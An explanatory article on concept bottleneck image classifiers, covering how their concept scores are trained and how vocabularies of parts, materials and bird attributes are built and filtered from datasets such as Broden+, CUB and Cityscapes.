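# Human-named concepts in interpretable image classifiers: how they are chosen and how well they explain predictions

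## How a concept bottleneck classifier works

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that predicts in two stages. It first scores an image on a fixed list of properties that people have names for, such as a hooked beak, a wheel or a glass surface, and then computes its answer from those scores alone. The properties are the model's concepts, and the full list is its concept vocabulary. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred works on CBMs in *What's in the Bottle?* and found that over 80% dealt only with images.

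Concept bottleneck classifiers address a problem with ordinary deep neural networks, which turn pixels into a label through a long series of learned numbers, few of which stand for anything a person could name. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gives the example of a radiologist who uses a network to grade knee arthritis. She may want to know whether the network detected a narrow joint space, or how its grade would change if she pointed out a bone spur. She can't do either with an ordinary network, because it has no labelled values for these features that she could read or change.

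### From image to label

Call the image x. An encoder g, usually a large network that somebody has already trained on other pictures, turns x into a vector of features z, which have no names. A concept layer h turns z into the concept scores c, one for each of the K concepts in the vocabulary. A label predictor f turns c into the label y:

z = g(x), c = h(z), y = f(c), and therefore y = f(h(g(x))).

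This is close to the notation of Knab and colleagues. Koh and colleagues fold the first two steps into one function and write f(g(x)).

The word "bottleneck" refers to c. The feature vector may have thousands of entries and c perhaps a hundred, and f receives only c. Two images with the same concept scores therefore get the same label, however else they differ. The corresponding statistical assumption is y ⊥ x | c, meaning that the image holds no further information about the label once the concepts are known. The model's predictions satisfy this by construction, but the true labels may not. For example, the scarlet macaw and the green-winged macaw are both large red parrots with hooked beaks, and a vocabulary that leaves out the colour of the wing band cannot separate them, however good the encoder is.

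A toy classifier with three concepts, three species and invented weights shows the arithmetic. Its label predictor is linear, so for each species it multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds the products.

| Concept | Score for this image | Weight for scarlet macaw | Weight for northern cardinal | Weight for mallard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked beak | 0.9 | +3 | −2 | −1 |
| Red plumage | 0.8 | +2 | +3 | −2 |
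| Webbed feet | 0.1 | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| Total | | 4.1 | 0.4 | −2.1 |

For the macaw, the beak contributes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, the plumage 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the feet 0.1 × −2 = −0.2, for a total of 4.1. The softmax function, the standard way to turn such totals into probabilities, raises e to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives the macaw a probability of 97%, the cardinal 2% and the mallard almost 0%.

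The explanation lists how much each concept contributed to the winning class. Here that class is macaw, chiefly because of the hooked beak and secondly because of the red plumage. A comparison with the runner-up, cardinal, is more informative. The macaw leads by 3.7 points. The beak adds 4.5 points to that lead, and the red plumage subtracts 0.8 because red is even stronger evidence for a cardinal. Someone who reads only the contributions to the winning class would wrongly conclude that the red plumage favoured the macaw over the cardinal.

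Real classifiers are larger than the toy model. The bird model of Koh and colleagues has 112 concepts and 200 species, and therefore 22,400 weights, so in practice a person looks at only the few largest contributions. Linear predictors are still by far the most common choice in the survey by Knab and colleagues, because each weight has a fixed meaning that holds for every image. Their drawback, as Marcos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, is that each concept has to contribute separately, regardless of which others are present. In the toy model, webbed feet subtract the same amount from the macaw's total whether the beak is hooked or straight. A non-linear predictor can let one concept's effect depend on another, but a person can no longer read the explanation from a table of weights. Koh and colleagues did use a non-linear predictor, a small three-layer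 network, for knee X-rays.

### Hard and soft scores

A hard concept score is either 0 or 1, while a soft score is graded. With a cut-off at 0.5, the bird above has the hard scores 1, 1 and 0, and so would the same bird if its plumage scored 0.55. Soft scores preserve this difference in plumage scores. They also suit the usual training methods, which improve a network by small adjustments, because a sudden jump between 0 and 1 does not show which adjustments would help. Most published models use soft scores. However, a soft score can carry information that the concept's name does not express, which researchers call leakage.

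A soft score can be a logit or a probability. A concept layer typically produces a logit, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. In their sequentially and jointly trained bird models (both described below), Koh and colleagues passed logits to the label predictor. When they passed probabilities in a joint model instead, its error rate rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, and they suspected that the sigmoid makes training harder. Probabilities are easier for a person to work with, though. To mark a concept as present in a model that uses logits, a person must first choose a logit value to represent "present", and Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the values in the training set.

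In either form, a low score can be ambiguous. Knab and colleagues observe that a score near zero may mean that the concept is absent, that the evidence for it is weak, or that the image does not show whether it is present. For example, a model might score "webbed feet" at 0.1 for a mallard on a pond because the feet are under water. That score correctly reflects what is visible in the photograph but is wrong about the duck, and the label predictor treats it the same way as a 0.1 for a bird without webbed feet.

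### Three ways of training

For each training image xᵢ, people supply the label yᵢ and the true concept values cᵢ. The model predicts the concept scores ĉᵢ = h(g(xᵢ)). The loss L_Y measures the error in the predicted label, and L_C measures the error in a single predicted concept j. Koh and colleagues compared three regimes, which differ in what the label predictor receives during training.

Independent training fits the two halves separately. The label predictor learns from the annotators' concept values, and the encoder and concept layer learn to reproduce those values:

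- f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)
- g and h minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(ĉᵢⱼ, cᵢⱼ)

In use, f still receives predicted scores. A predictor trained on clean zeros and ones must then work from values like 0.9 and 0.1, some of which are wrong.

Sequential training removes that mismatch. It fits g and h as above, freezes them, and only then fits the label predictor, on the predicted scores:

- f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(ĉᵢ), yᵢ)

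If the detector for webbed feet is unreliable, f can now learn to give it less weight.

Joint training fits everything at once:

- f, g and h minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(ĉᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(ĉᵢⱼ, cᵢⱼ) ]

The constant λ sets how much weight training gives to concept errors relative to label errors. As λ approaches zero, joint training produces an ordinary classifier with K units in one of its layers, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues picked the value that gave the best labels while the concepts stayed accurate, which was 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. Joint training gives the model the most freedom to improve its labels, but it can also most easily shift the score for "hooked beak" towards whatever helps to tell species apart. No regime has become standard. Knab and colleagues found both joint and sequential training in wide use, and noted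 that independent training can require concept labels for both halves of the model, which many datasets lack.

### Scores without concept labels

All of these losses require concept annotations, which are expensive to collect. CLIP offers a way to avoid this annotation. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Within each batch, training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the matching pairs and lowered that of the mismatched pairs. The encoders therefore map images and text into the same vector space, so anyone can score an image against any phrase, such as "a bird with a hooked beak", without images labelled for beak shape.

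*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) describes how to build a concept layer from image and phrase vectors. Each concept's score is the inner product of the image vector and the phrase vector, rescaled so that the lowest value in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Only the label predictor still needs training. A score of 1 means that the image matches the phrase as well as the best-matching training image did. That is a weaker claim than "the beak is hooked", and the difference is easy to forget when the score is labelled with the concept's name.

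A sparse autoencoder learns recurring patterns without the list of phrases that CLIP needs. It is a small network trained on vectors from inside a larger model. Its encoder maps each vector to a much longer list of activations, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies the method to a language model, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the activations, which keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given input. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the method to image vectors. The dictionary entries have no names, so a person or another model has to examine what activates each one and name it.

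### Concepts inside the model and explanations added later

Many explanation methods analyse a classifier after training, without changing it. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) distinguish these post-hoc methods from models that are explainable by design, in which concepts form an intermediate layer and so influence the prediction. A common post-hoc explanation is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a prediction. A bright patch on a bird's head shows where those pixels are, but not whether the shape of the beak or the colour of the crown mattered. Poeta and colleagues also cite work in which explanations of this type, computed from the network's gradients, could stay the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. This casts doubt on whether such explanations describe how the network works.

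Post-hoc methods can also use named concepts. The simplest is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from the internal features of a finished network. Koh and colleagues trained probes on an ordinary bird classifier and found that they got about 9% of the concept values wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even a perfect probe would not show that the network uses a concept, since the features may contain information about a hooked beak that doesn't affect the prediction.

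If a network predicts the species and the concepts separately from shared features, changing its output for "hooked beak" doesn't change the predicted species, because the species prediction doesn't depend on the concept scores. If the label predictor receives both the concept scores and the image features, changing the beak score does affect the prediction, but the features may still contain information about the original beak. A concept score has the role that the explanation assigns to it only if every path from the image to the label passes through the concept scores c.

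That guarantee covers only the last step. The encoder and the concept layer of a CBM are as opaque as any other deep network. In the toy example, we know that a number labeled "hooked beak" entered the macaw's total with a weight of 3, but we would need to test whether that number measures beaks.

### Forerunners

The idea predates the dominance of deep networks in computer vision. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for traits that can be named, such as eyeglasses, a round jaw or grey hair. To decide whether two photographs showed the same person, a final classifier compared only their trait scores. This cut the error on a standard benchmark by 24% relative to the best earlier method. A second set of classifiers measured how closely parts of a face resembled those of particular reference people, which doesn't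 require naming any traits. That set cut the error by 26%, and the two sets together cut it by 32%, so the named traits had evidently left out some useful information.

In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used an attribute layer to recognise animals for which the system had no training pictures. They described 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, and the system recognised the unseen animals from their descriptions alone. In *Describing Objects by Their Attributes*, Farhadi and colleagues (2009) combined named attributes, such as "spotty", with unnamed ones that only separate one group of objects from another, such as dogs from sheep.

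A year later, *Object Bank*, by Li, Su and colleagues, used whole objects as the intermediate concepts. They ran 200 object detectors over each picture at 12 scales, recorded the strongest responses in different parts of the frame, and gave the resulting 50,000 or so numbers to a linear classifier that named the scene. It reached 37.6% accuracy on a set of 67 kinds of indoor scene, up from a previous best of 26%. In a control test on sports scenes, detectors with random weights did markedly worse, so the gain came from what the detectors had learned about objects. End-to-end neural networks soon overtook such systems, as Koh and colleagues recount, and bottlenecks were then used mainly for problems with very few training examples.

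Bottleneck classifiers later returned with deep networks on both sides of the bottleneck. In *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018) replaced the image with text. One network wrote a caption, others generated a series of questions about the picture and answered them, and the classifier worked from the caption, questions and answers. Compared with methods that use image features directly, this approach performed about 5% worse at assigning several labels to a picture and about 10% better at finding similar pictures. A person can read all the text that enters the classifier, but the next step is harder to interpret because another network compresses the text into a vector of 512 unnamed numbers.

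Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019), in *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, applied the bottleneck to segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. They inserted a layer of part and material detectors into an already trained network for street scenes and retrained the layers after it. A semantic bottleneck is a layer like this one, in which each channel represents one concept.

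The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for one class is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region, divided by the number in at least one of them, and mIoU is the average over all classes. If a model marks 80 pixels as car, the car covers 100, and 60 pixels coincide, the class scores 60/120, or 50%. Every class counts equally in the average, so a model that labels the road correctly but misses the motorcycles scores poorly, even with nearly all pixels correct.

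Koh and colleagues named concept bottleneck models in 2020 and showed how to turn almost any network into one by resizing a layer to K units, one per concept, and adding a loss that ties each unit to its concept. They tested the method on 11,788 photographs of birds and on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts. The survey by Knab and colleagues includes two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

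### Inspection and correction

Most of the interest in concept bottleneck classifiers comes from two promises. The first is that a person can inspect a prediction by reading its concept scores and weights, which also help to locate mistakes. If a bird with a straight beak scores 0.9 for "curved beak", the concept layer has made an error. When the scores are correct but the predicted species is wrong, the fault is in the label predictor.

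The second is that a person can correct a prediction. Suppose the bird is really a cardinal, and a leaf across its beak led to the score of 0.9 for "hooked beak". A birdwatcher changes that score to 0, and the totals become 1.4 for the macaw, 2.2 for the cardinal and −1.2 for the mallard. The model now predicts a cardinal, with a probability of 67%, without any retraining. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. It changes a value inside the model and doesn't show that the concept causes anything in the world. For example, swelling does not cause arthritis, but if the two usually occur together, correcting the swelling score can still make the predicted grade more accurate.

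Both promises depend on each score measuring the concept it is named after. If the "hooked beak" score actually tracks the jungle foliage behind most macaws, the explanation misleads readers about the prediction, and the birdwatcher who sets the score to 0 removes the foliage's effect on the prediction instead of the beak's.

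## Vocabularies of parts, materials and attributes annotated by people

A detector for "hooked beak" or "wheel" is trained on images that people have labelled. Before that, someone has to decide which words go on the list, how finely they divide up an object, and what counts as an example. Many of the lists still in use date from the 2010s. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) used the bird dataset CUB, from 2011, and two datasets of object parts, Pascal-Part and PartImageNet, to test concept bottleneck models that learn from labelled concepts.

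### Parts, materials and attributes

A part is a named piece of an object. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) add in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* that it should have some functional meaning, as a head or a leg does. A material is the substance of a surface, such as glass or metal. A pixel on the front of a car may belong to both the part "windshield" and the material "glass". Losch and colleagues trained their part detectors and material detectors separately because a classifier that picks one label per pixel could not assign both.

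"Attribute" is a broader term than "part" or "material". *Describing Textures in the Wild* (Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues, 2013) defines a visual attribute as a property of an object that people can measure by eye and that carries a meaning, such as the shape of a hat or the colour of a ball. Attributes are not tied to particular materials. Leaves and marble can both be veined, and one slab of marble can be both veined and cracked while another is neither. The paper treats materials as objective and texture attributes as partly a matter of human judgement, so two careful people may disagree about whether a surface is "veined" without either being wrong. Many bird attributes, such as "red belly", combine a property with a part.

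### The sources of Broden

Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, combines five earlier datasets into one vocabulary that ranges from colours to whole scenes. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built it for *Network Dissection* to check which concepts, if any, individual units of a trained network respond to. The five datasets were made in very different ways.

ADE20K, which Bau and colleagues call ADE, supplies scenes, objects and parts. A single expert outlined the contents of about 25,000 images and added a name to a dictionary for each new kind of thing. The dictionary reached 3,169 names, 476 of them for parts. Pascal-Context adds more objects. Pascal-Part comes from *Detect What You Can* (2014), for which Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues outlined body parts in an existing photo collection. They wanted to detect animals in awkward poses, where the head may be easier to find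 than the whole animal.

The materials come from OpenSurfaces. *Crowdsourcing creates a database of surfaces* (Steele, 2013) describes how researchers at Cornell University collected photographs with tags such as "kitchen" and "bedroom" and paid about 2,000 online workers to select surfaces and name their materials. The workers first typed the names into a text box. Many American walls are drywall, but workers in other countries typed "concrete" or "plaster", so the researchers switched to a drop-down list. This limited the workers to materials the researchers had thought of.

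The fifth source is the Describable Textures Dataset. Cimpoi and colleagues started with 98 English words that psychologists had collected. They removed words about surface shape, such as "corrugated", and words with no definite look, such as "messy". They also merged near-synonyms such as "coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed", which left 47 words.

Bau and colleagues added colours by computer, giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names. The result has six kinds of concept:

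| Kind | Labels | Source | What a label covers | Average image samples per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | Whole image | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | Outlined region | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | Outlined region | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | Outlined region | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures | Whole image | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | Computed | Single pixels | 59,250 |

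The rows add up to 1,376 labels, but Bau and colleagues tested units against 1,197 concepts. The difference may come from words such as "door", which can name both an object and a part.

### Merging five lists into one

Raw labels are untidy even within one dataset. *Self-Supervised Learning of Object Parts for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) lists 111 part names from the street scenes in ADE20K, among them "cloud" and "clouds", "drain pipe" and "pipe drain", and "left arm" and "right arm". If such labels stayed separate, a detector that found every cloud would still score badly, because half of its correct answers might be listed under the other name.

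To build Broden, Bau and colleagues turned every label into an ordinary English word and merged labels that shared a synonym. They ignored words of position such as "left" and "top", so "left arm" and "right arm" both became "arm". This pools the examples of both arms, but a model that learns its concepts from Broden has no concept for "left headlight" and cannot be used to check whether only one headlight is visible.

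Merging labels by synonym can also combine labels for different things. "Machine" can mean a car, but it can also mean many other things, which could then have ended up under the same label as cars. Bau and colleagues listed 29 such over-general words and excluded them from the merging. Finally, they dropped every label with fewer than 10 image samples. Ten samples are enough for a rough check of whether a unit responds to a concept, but far too few to train a reliable detector.

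Their own example shows what happens to a single pixel. In Pascal-Part it has the label "left front cat leg", and the cat is black. In Broden the pixel has three labels:

- "cat", which it shares with cats from the other datasets
- "leg", which it shares with other legs
- "black", which comes from the computed colours

The labels no longer include "left front". The three that remain can all apply to the same pixel, because Broden marks each concept separately as present or absent. But "leg" no longer specifies whose leg it is, and we can tell that it belongs to a cat only because the same pixel is also labeled "cat".

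### Broden+

Checking units requires less data than training a segmentation network, which needs many examples of every label. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding*, found Broden too unbalanced for training and produced a stricter version, Broden+. They kept an object only if it appeared in at least 50 images and covered at least 50,000 pixels in total, and a part only if it appeared in at least 20 images. They also manually removed objects and parts with conceptually inconsistent labels.

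Broden+ merges material labels that had too few examples, combining stone and concrete into "stone", and clear and opaque plastic into "plastic". It excludes materials that appear in fewer than 50 images, which leaves 26 materials. The dataset has 57,095 images, including 22,210 from ADE20K and 19,142 from OpenSurfaces.

The thresholds help the detectors but make the explanations less precise. A network with these concepts gives a concrete wall and a stone wall the same material, even when the image clearly shows the difference. It also doesn't distinguish clear plastic from opaque plastic, which differ even more in appearance. A person explaining why a model mistook a plastic sheet for a window would probably want to mention that the sheet was clear.

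Losch and colleagues started from Broden+ to build their semantic bottleneck. They counted 351 part concepts and 26 material concepts in Broden+, and judged 70 of these 377 relevant to street scenes.

### One wheel or several

Xiao and colleagues, however, list only 152 part classes in the same dataset, across 77 kinds of object. The counts probably differ because Losch and colleagues counted each pair of object and part. Their appendix lists wheels separately for cars, vans, trucks, buses, bicycles and motorbikes, so "wheel" counts as six concepts.

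Both counts are defensible because a part is always a part of something. ADE20K attaches each part to a particular object, and parts can have parts of their own. A rim belongs to a wheel, which belongs to a car, and a knob belongs to a door, which may belong to a cabinet. *Visual Recognition by Request* (2022) measures accuracy on ADE20K at three levels, such as car, wheel and rim. Xiao and colleagues used the relation in training by counting the error for a part only inside the region of the object it belongs to.

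Suppose a model has one "wheel" concept for all objects. A car and a bicycle both score 1 on it, so the label predictor needs another concept, perhaps "windshield" or "saddle", to tell them apart. The detector can learn from every wheel in the dataset, which helps with rare vehicles, but it has to recognize both thin spoked wheels and squat ones with hubcaps. If parts with the same name always share a concept, a cat's leg and a chair's leg do too, although they look little alike.

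If "wheel of a car" and "wheel of a bicycle" are separate concepts, each detector has a more uniform set of examples, and one high score nearly determines the class. But to tell a car's wheel from a van's, the detector probably has to use the rest of the vehicle, so it has already recognised the car before the label predictor runs. The resulting explanation, "this is a car because it has a car's wheel", is a poor one. Losch and colleagues left whole objects such as "car" out of their vocabulary because including them would only move the segmentation task to an earlier layer, and wheels specific to one type of vehicle bring back part of that problem.

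A single "wheel" concept shared across object classes makes explanations more informative, while a separate wheel concept for each class makes classification easier. A reader who sees "wheel" in an explanation needs to know which kind it is.

### From 312 bird attributes to 112

The 11,788 bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used come from the dataset CUB-200-2011. Wah, Branson and colleagues based its vocabulary on an online tool for identifying birds (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011). The vocabulary has 28 groups of attributes, mostly about the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the body, and 312 possible answers in all, including 15 for belly colour.

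Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, answered these questions for every photograph. According to Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, one worker described each image and rated the certainty of each answer from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). Five workers also clicked the position of each of 15 points on the bird's body, and Wah and colleagues took the median. CUB therefore records, for example, that the belly is red and where the belly is, but it has no outline of the red area.

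The full set amounts to about 3.7 million yes-or-no labels (11,788 × 312). Koh and colleagues considered them too noisy to use directly. The workers were not bird experts, and where one chose "red" for a belly, another looking at the same species chose "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the labels in two steps:

1. Within each species, they set an attribute to 1 for every photograph if more than half of the photographs had it, and to 0 for every photograph otherwise.
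2. They then kept only the attributes with the value 1 in at least 10 of the 200 species.

This left 112 attributes. The following example, with invented numbers, takes one species with 60 photographs:

| Attribute | Photographs with the attribute | Value for the species | Species with value 1 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 45 of 60 (75%) | 1 | 60 | Yes |
| Red belly | 27 of 60 (45%) | 0 | 14 | Yes |
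| Rufous belly | 24 of 60 (40%) | 0 | 6 | No |

All 60 photographs are now labelled as having a black wing, including the 15 in which the worker did not see one. In 51 of the 60 photographs, a worker called the belly red or rufous, but neither colour was chosen for more than half of the photographs, so the species is assigned neither. The second step then removes "rufous belly" from the vocabulary for all species.

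These are class-level labels, which all images of a class share, as opposed to instance-level labels, which people give to each image separately. The conversion replaces 3.7 million judgements with 22,400 values, 112 for each species. It removes most random mistakes by single workers, but also real differences between birds of one species. A male northern cardinal is red and a female mostly brown, so if more than half of the photographs show males, the females are labelled red too. Koh and colleagues acknowledge exceptions for sex, age and hidden body parts, but regard the approximation as mostly true for this dataset. Saralajew and colleagues found that class-level and instance-level labels agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs.

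The second step has a less obvious drawback. An attribute found in only three species is hard to learn, but it is also what a birdwatcher looks for first, because it rules out the other 197. For their knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues likewise dropped 8 of 18 clinical features, including all four that describe cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images. There were too few examples to learn these features, and including them made the predicted grades worse. The decision was reasonable, but it left the model without a cyst score that a radiologist could correct.

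### Detail, location, labour and gaps

The datasets differ in what they allow a concept to mean:

| Dataset | Finest level of detail | Location of the concept | Labelled by | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | Parts of parts | Outline | One expert | Many parts unlabelled in training images |
| Pascal-Part | Body parts and other object parts | Outline | Research team | Only 20 kinds of object |
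| OpenSurfaces | Materials | Outline | About 2,000 online workers | Photographs of home interiors |
| Describable Textures | 47 texture words | None, whole image | Online workers, five per question | Nothing about objects |
| CUB | Colour, pattern or shape of a body part | Points on the body | Online workers | Birds only |
| Knee X-rays | Clinical signs in named areas of the joint | None, whole image | Radiologists | Rare signs dropped |

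Researchers can test whether a concept detector uses the right part of an image if annotators have outlined the concept, but not if they have only labeled the whole image. A detector for "red belly" trained only on whole-image labels may use any part of the image that helps it predict the label.

Detailed annotations and those that mark locations are expensive to collect. In *PartImageNet*, He, Yang and colleagues attribute the shortage of part datasets outside images of people to the difficulty and high cost of outlining parts. But the cost depends heavily on how the task is set up. According to Steele, each material in OpenSurfaces cost about $3 at first and about 10 cents after the researchers redesigned the interface. Cimpoi and colleagues reduced the number of questions. Asking about all 46 remaining words for each of 5,640 textures would have taken some 260,000 questions, each put to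 five people. They asked every question for only 12 images per word, worked out which words tend to occur together, and asked only about the likely words for the other images. With roughly 10 questions per image, they recovered every attribute for at least three quarters of the images.

A single expert is slower than a crowd but more consistent. Zhou and colleagues had their annotator label 61 ADE20K images again after six months, and 82.4% of the pixels received the same label. The annotator had given the same object a different name, such as "car" and "truck", in 6.0% of the pixels, but most of these were in a few images and the median was 0.3%. Two experienced outside annotators disagreed with the expert on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels. For the one who disagreed less, most of the disagreement came from objects that the outsider had not labelled. However, relying on one expert also means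 that ADE20K's vocabulary reflects one person's judgment about where one category ends and another begins.

The most misleading gaps are missing labels that look like negative ones. Cimpoi and colleagues assumed that a texture lacked every attribute they had not asked about. OpenSurfaces leaves some surfaces in a photograph unlabelled, and Xiao and colleagues ignored those areas in training so that the network would not learn that a blank region has no material. In the X-rays used by Koh and colleagues, radiologists had recorded most of the clinical signs only for patients with definite arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and everyone else's were entered as zeros. The concepts therefore could not tell the two lowest grades apart for most knees, so Koh and colleagues merged those grades and trained the model on four grades instead of five.

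## Choosing parts and materials for street-scene segmentation

In 2019, Losch and colleagues added a semantic bottleneck to a street-scene segmentation network. They took its concepts from Broden+, although few Broden+ photographs show streets from a driver's position. The network segmented images from Cityscapes, a collection of urban scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries. Annotators had given each pixel one of 19 classes: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. Of the images with detailed labels, 2,975 are for training and 500 for validation.

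A segmentation network assigns a class to every location in an image, so it needs a score for each concept there. The scores for each concept form a map of the image. A point on a car door should score high on the "door" and "metal" maps, and a point on the tyre on the "wheel" and "rubber" maps.

### Why "car" is not a concept

Losch and colleagues excluded every concept at the level of the classes themselves, even though a detector for whole cars would have helped most in finding cars. If the bottleneck had one channel for each of the 19 classes, the label predictor f could pass the scores on unchanged, so that y = f(c) = c. The network would then distinguish cars from buses entirely in the layers before the bottleneck, which nobody can interpret, and the explanation for predicting a car would be that the car score was high.

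If the concepts are parts and materials, the later layers still have to combine them to predict the class, and mistakes are easier to diagnose. If the network labels a glass bus shelter as a bus, for example, a high score for "bus" would only repeat the error. High scores for "glass" and "window of a bus" and a low score for "wheel of a bus" would suggest that the shelter's panes caused the mistake.

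The rule is hard to apply strictly. Losch and colleagues kept "foliage" as a material, but most foliage on a street belongs to the class vegetation, so this channel detects nearly the same thing as a "vegetation" channel would. The part "cloud" appears in only some skies, and "crosswalk" covers only a small share of the road, so the vocabulary has no part that a person would expect to score high for a clear sky or plain asphalt.

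### From 377 concepts to 70

Losch and colleagues chose the parts and materials by hand. They removed the parts of furniture, household appliances and animals. They also removed 15 of the 26 materials, leaving brick, fabric, foliage, glass, metal, plastic, rubber, skin, stone, tile and wood.

The parts, by contrast, each belong to an object:

| Object in Broden+ | Parts in the vocabulary |
|---|---|
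| Car | Window, door, wheel, headlight, mirror, roof, taillight, windshield, bumper |
| Building | Wall, roof, door, window, shop |
| Person | Head, hair, eyebrow, eye, ear, nose, mouth, torso, back, arm, hand, leg, foot |
| Bicycle | Wheel, handle, saddle, chain |
| Motorcycle | Wheel, headlight, handle |
| Truck | Wheel, windshield |
| Bus | Window, door, wheel, headlight, mirror |
| Train | Head, headlight, head roof, coach roof |
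| Road | Crosswalk |
| Sky | Cloud |
| Van (not a Cityscapes class) | Window, door, wheel, headlight, taillight, windshield |
| Lamp (not a Cityscapes class) | Arm, shade, bulb |
| Sidewalk, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, rider | None |

This list has 56 parts, although Losch and colleagues count 59. Their summary gives 14 parts for a person, 6 for a bus and 5 for a train, but the detailed list has 13, 5 and 4. The journal version, *Semantic Bottlenecks* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2021), repeats the 56-part list and still gives the total as 70 concepts. One of the missing parts may be the licence plate, which the 2019 text mentions as a part removed from the smaller vocabularies. The experiments used 59 part channels, so the published list leaves three of the 70 channels unnamed.

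The 56 listed parts use only 33 different words. There are six kinds of wheel, five kinds of headlight, and four kinds each of window and door. Trucks have only two listed parts, both of which cars and vans also have.

Nine of the 19 classes have no parts of their own, though other concepts can help identify some of them. A rider has the parts of a person, close to those of a bicycle or motorcycle, and the foliage concept applies to most vegetation. A fence may score high on wood or metal, and a sidewalk on stone or tile, but so do many other surfaces. Traffic signs and traffic lights are even harder to identify. The vocabulary does not include the shape and colour that make a sign recognisable, and a person reading the scores could at best learn that the object is made of metal or plastic.

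These gaps reflect the available labels, since the missing classes also have parts that people can name. For their 2021 paper, Losch and colleagues labelled 100 Cityscapes images with 40 concepts, including the curb of a sidewalk, the trunk and crown of a tree, the face of a traffic sign, and the case and lamp of a traffic light. They used these images to test the bottleneck, not to train it.

Larger sets of part labels for Cityscapes came only after the 2019 study. *Cityscapes-Panoptic-Parts and PASCAL-Panoptic-Parts datasets for Scene Understanding* (2020) added 23 part classes to all 2,975 training and 500 validation images. According to *Part-aware Panoptic Segmentation* (2021), these labels cover cars, trucks, buses, persons and riders, so eight of the nine classes without parts would still have none. The labels include "chassis", which means whatever is left of a vehicle's body after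 the other parts. The 2019 vocabulary has no such label, so a point on the hood of a car matches no listed part, and the network has to classify it from "metal" and from the scores around it.

### Building the bottleneck

Losch and colleagues started from PSPNet, a segmentation network already trained on the 19 classes. It processes an image in a series of blocks, then averages the resulting features over regions of several sizes, a step called pyramid pooling, so that each location also carries information about its surroundings. They chose it because it performed well and because its simple sequence of layers makes it easy to cut.

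Let xᵢ be the vector of features at one location after layer i. Two linear maps turn it into concept scores:

- f_parts(xᵢ) = W_parts · xᵢ + b_parts
- f_materials(xᵢ) = W_materials · xᵢ + b_materials

Each concept has one row of weights and one constant, so W_parts has 59 rows and W_materials has 11, with matching constants in b_parts and b_materials. After the fourth block, xᵢ has 1,024 entries, so the two maps together contain 70 × 1,024 weights and 70 constants, or 71,750 numbers. The network uses the same weights and constants at every location, and joins the two maps' outputs at each location into a vector of 70 scores.

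The construction then has two training phases:

1. Losch and colleagues froze PSPNet and trained only the two maps, on Broden+. At each labelled location, the loss for the parts was −log(e^(s_k) / Σⱼ e^(s_j)), where s_k is the score of the correct part and the sum runs over all the parts. The materials had a separate loss of the same form.
2. They inserted the maps into PSPNet, replaced the first layer after them with one that accepts 70 inputs, and retrained all the later layers on Cityscapes. The earlier layers and the two maps stayed frozen.

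Losch, Fritz and Schiele explain in *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, a short workshop version of their work, that they froze the network in the first phase because nobody had labelled the Broden+ concepts on Cityscapes images. Training everything at once would also have required them to balance the concept losses against the segmentation loss.

This procedure resembles Koh and colleagues' sequential training because the concept maps stay frozen in the second phase. But Koh and colleagues trained their encoder to predict concepts, whereas PSPNet's earlier layers had learned to separate the 19 Cityscapes classes. A linear map can easily learn "window of a car" from features that already distinguish cars from buses, so the score may reflect the car more than the window.

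The images in the two training sets also look different, and neither phase tests the detectors on street scenes. A "wood" detector that works on photographs of kitchens may respond to something other than wood in a photograph of a wet road, and the later layers will learn to use that response if it improves the predictions.

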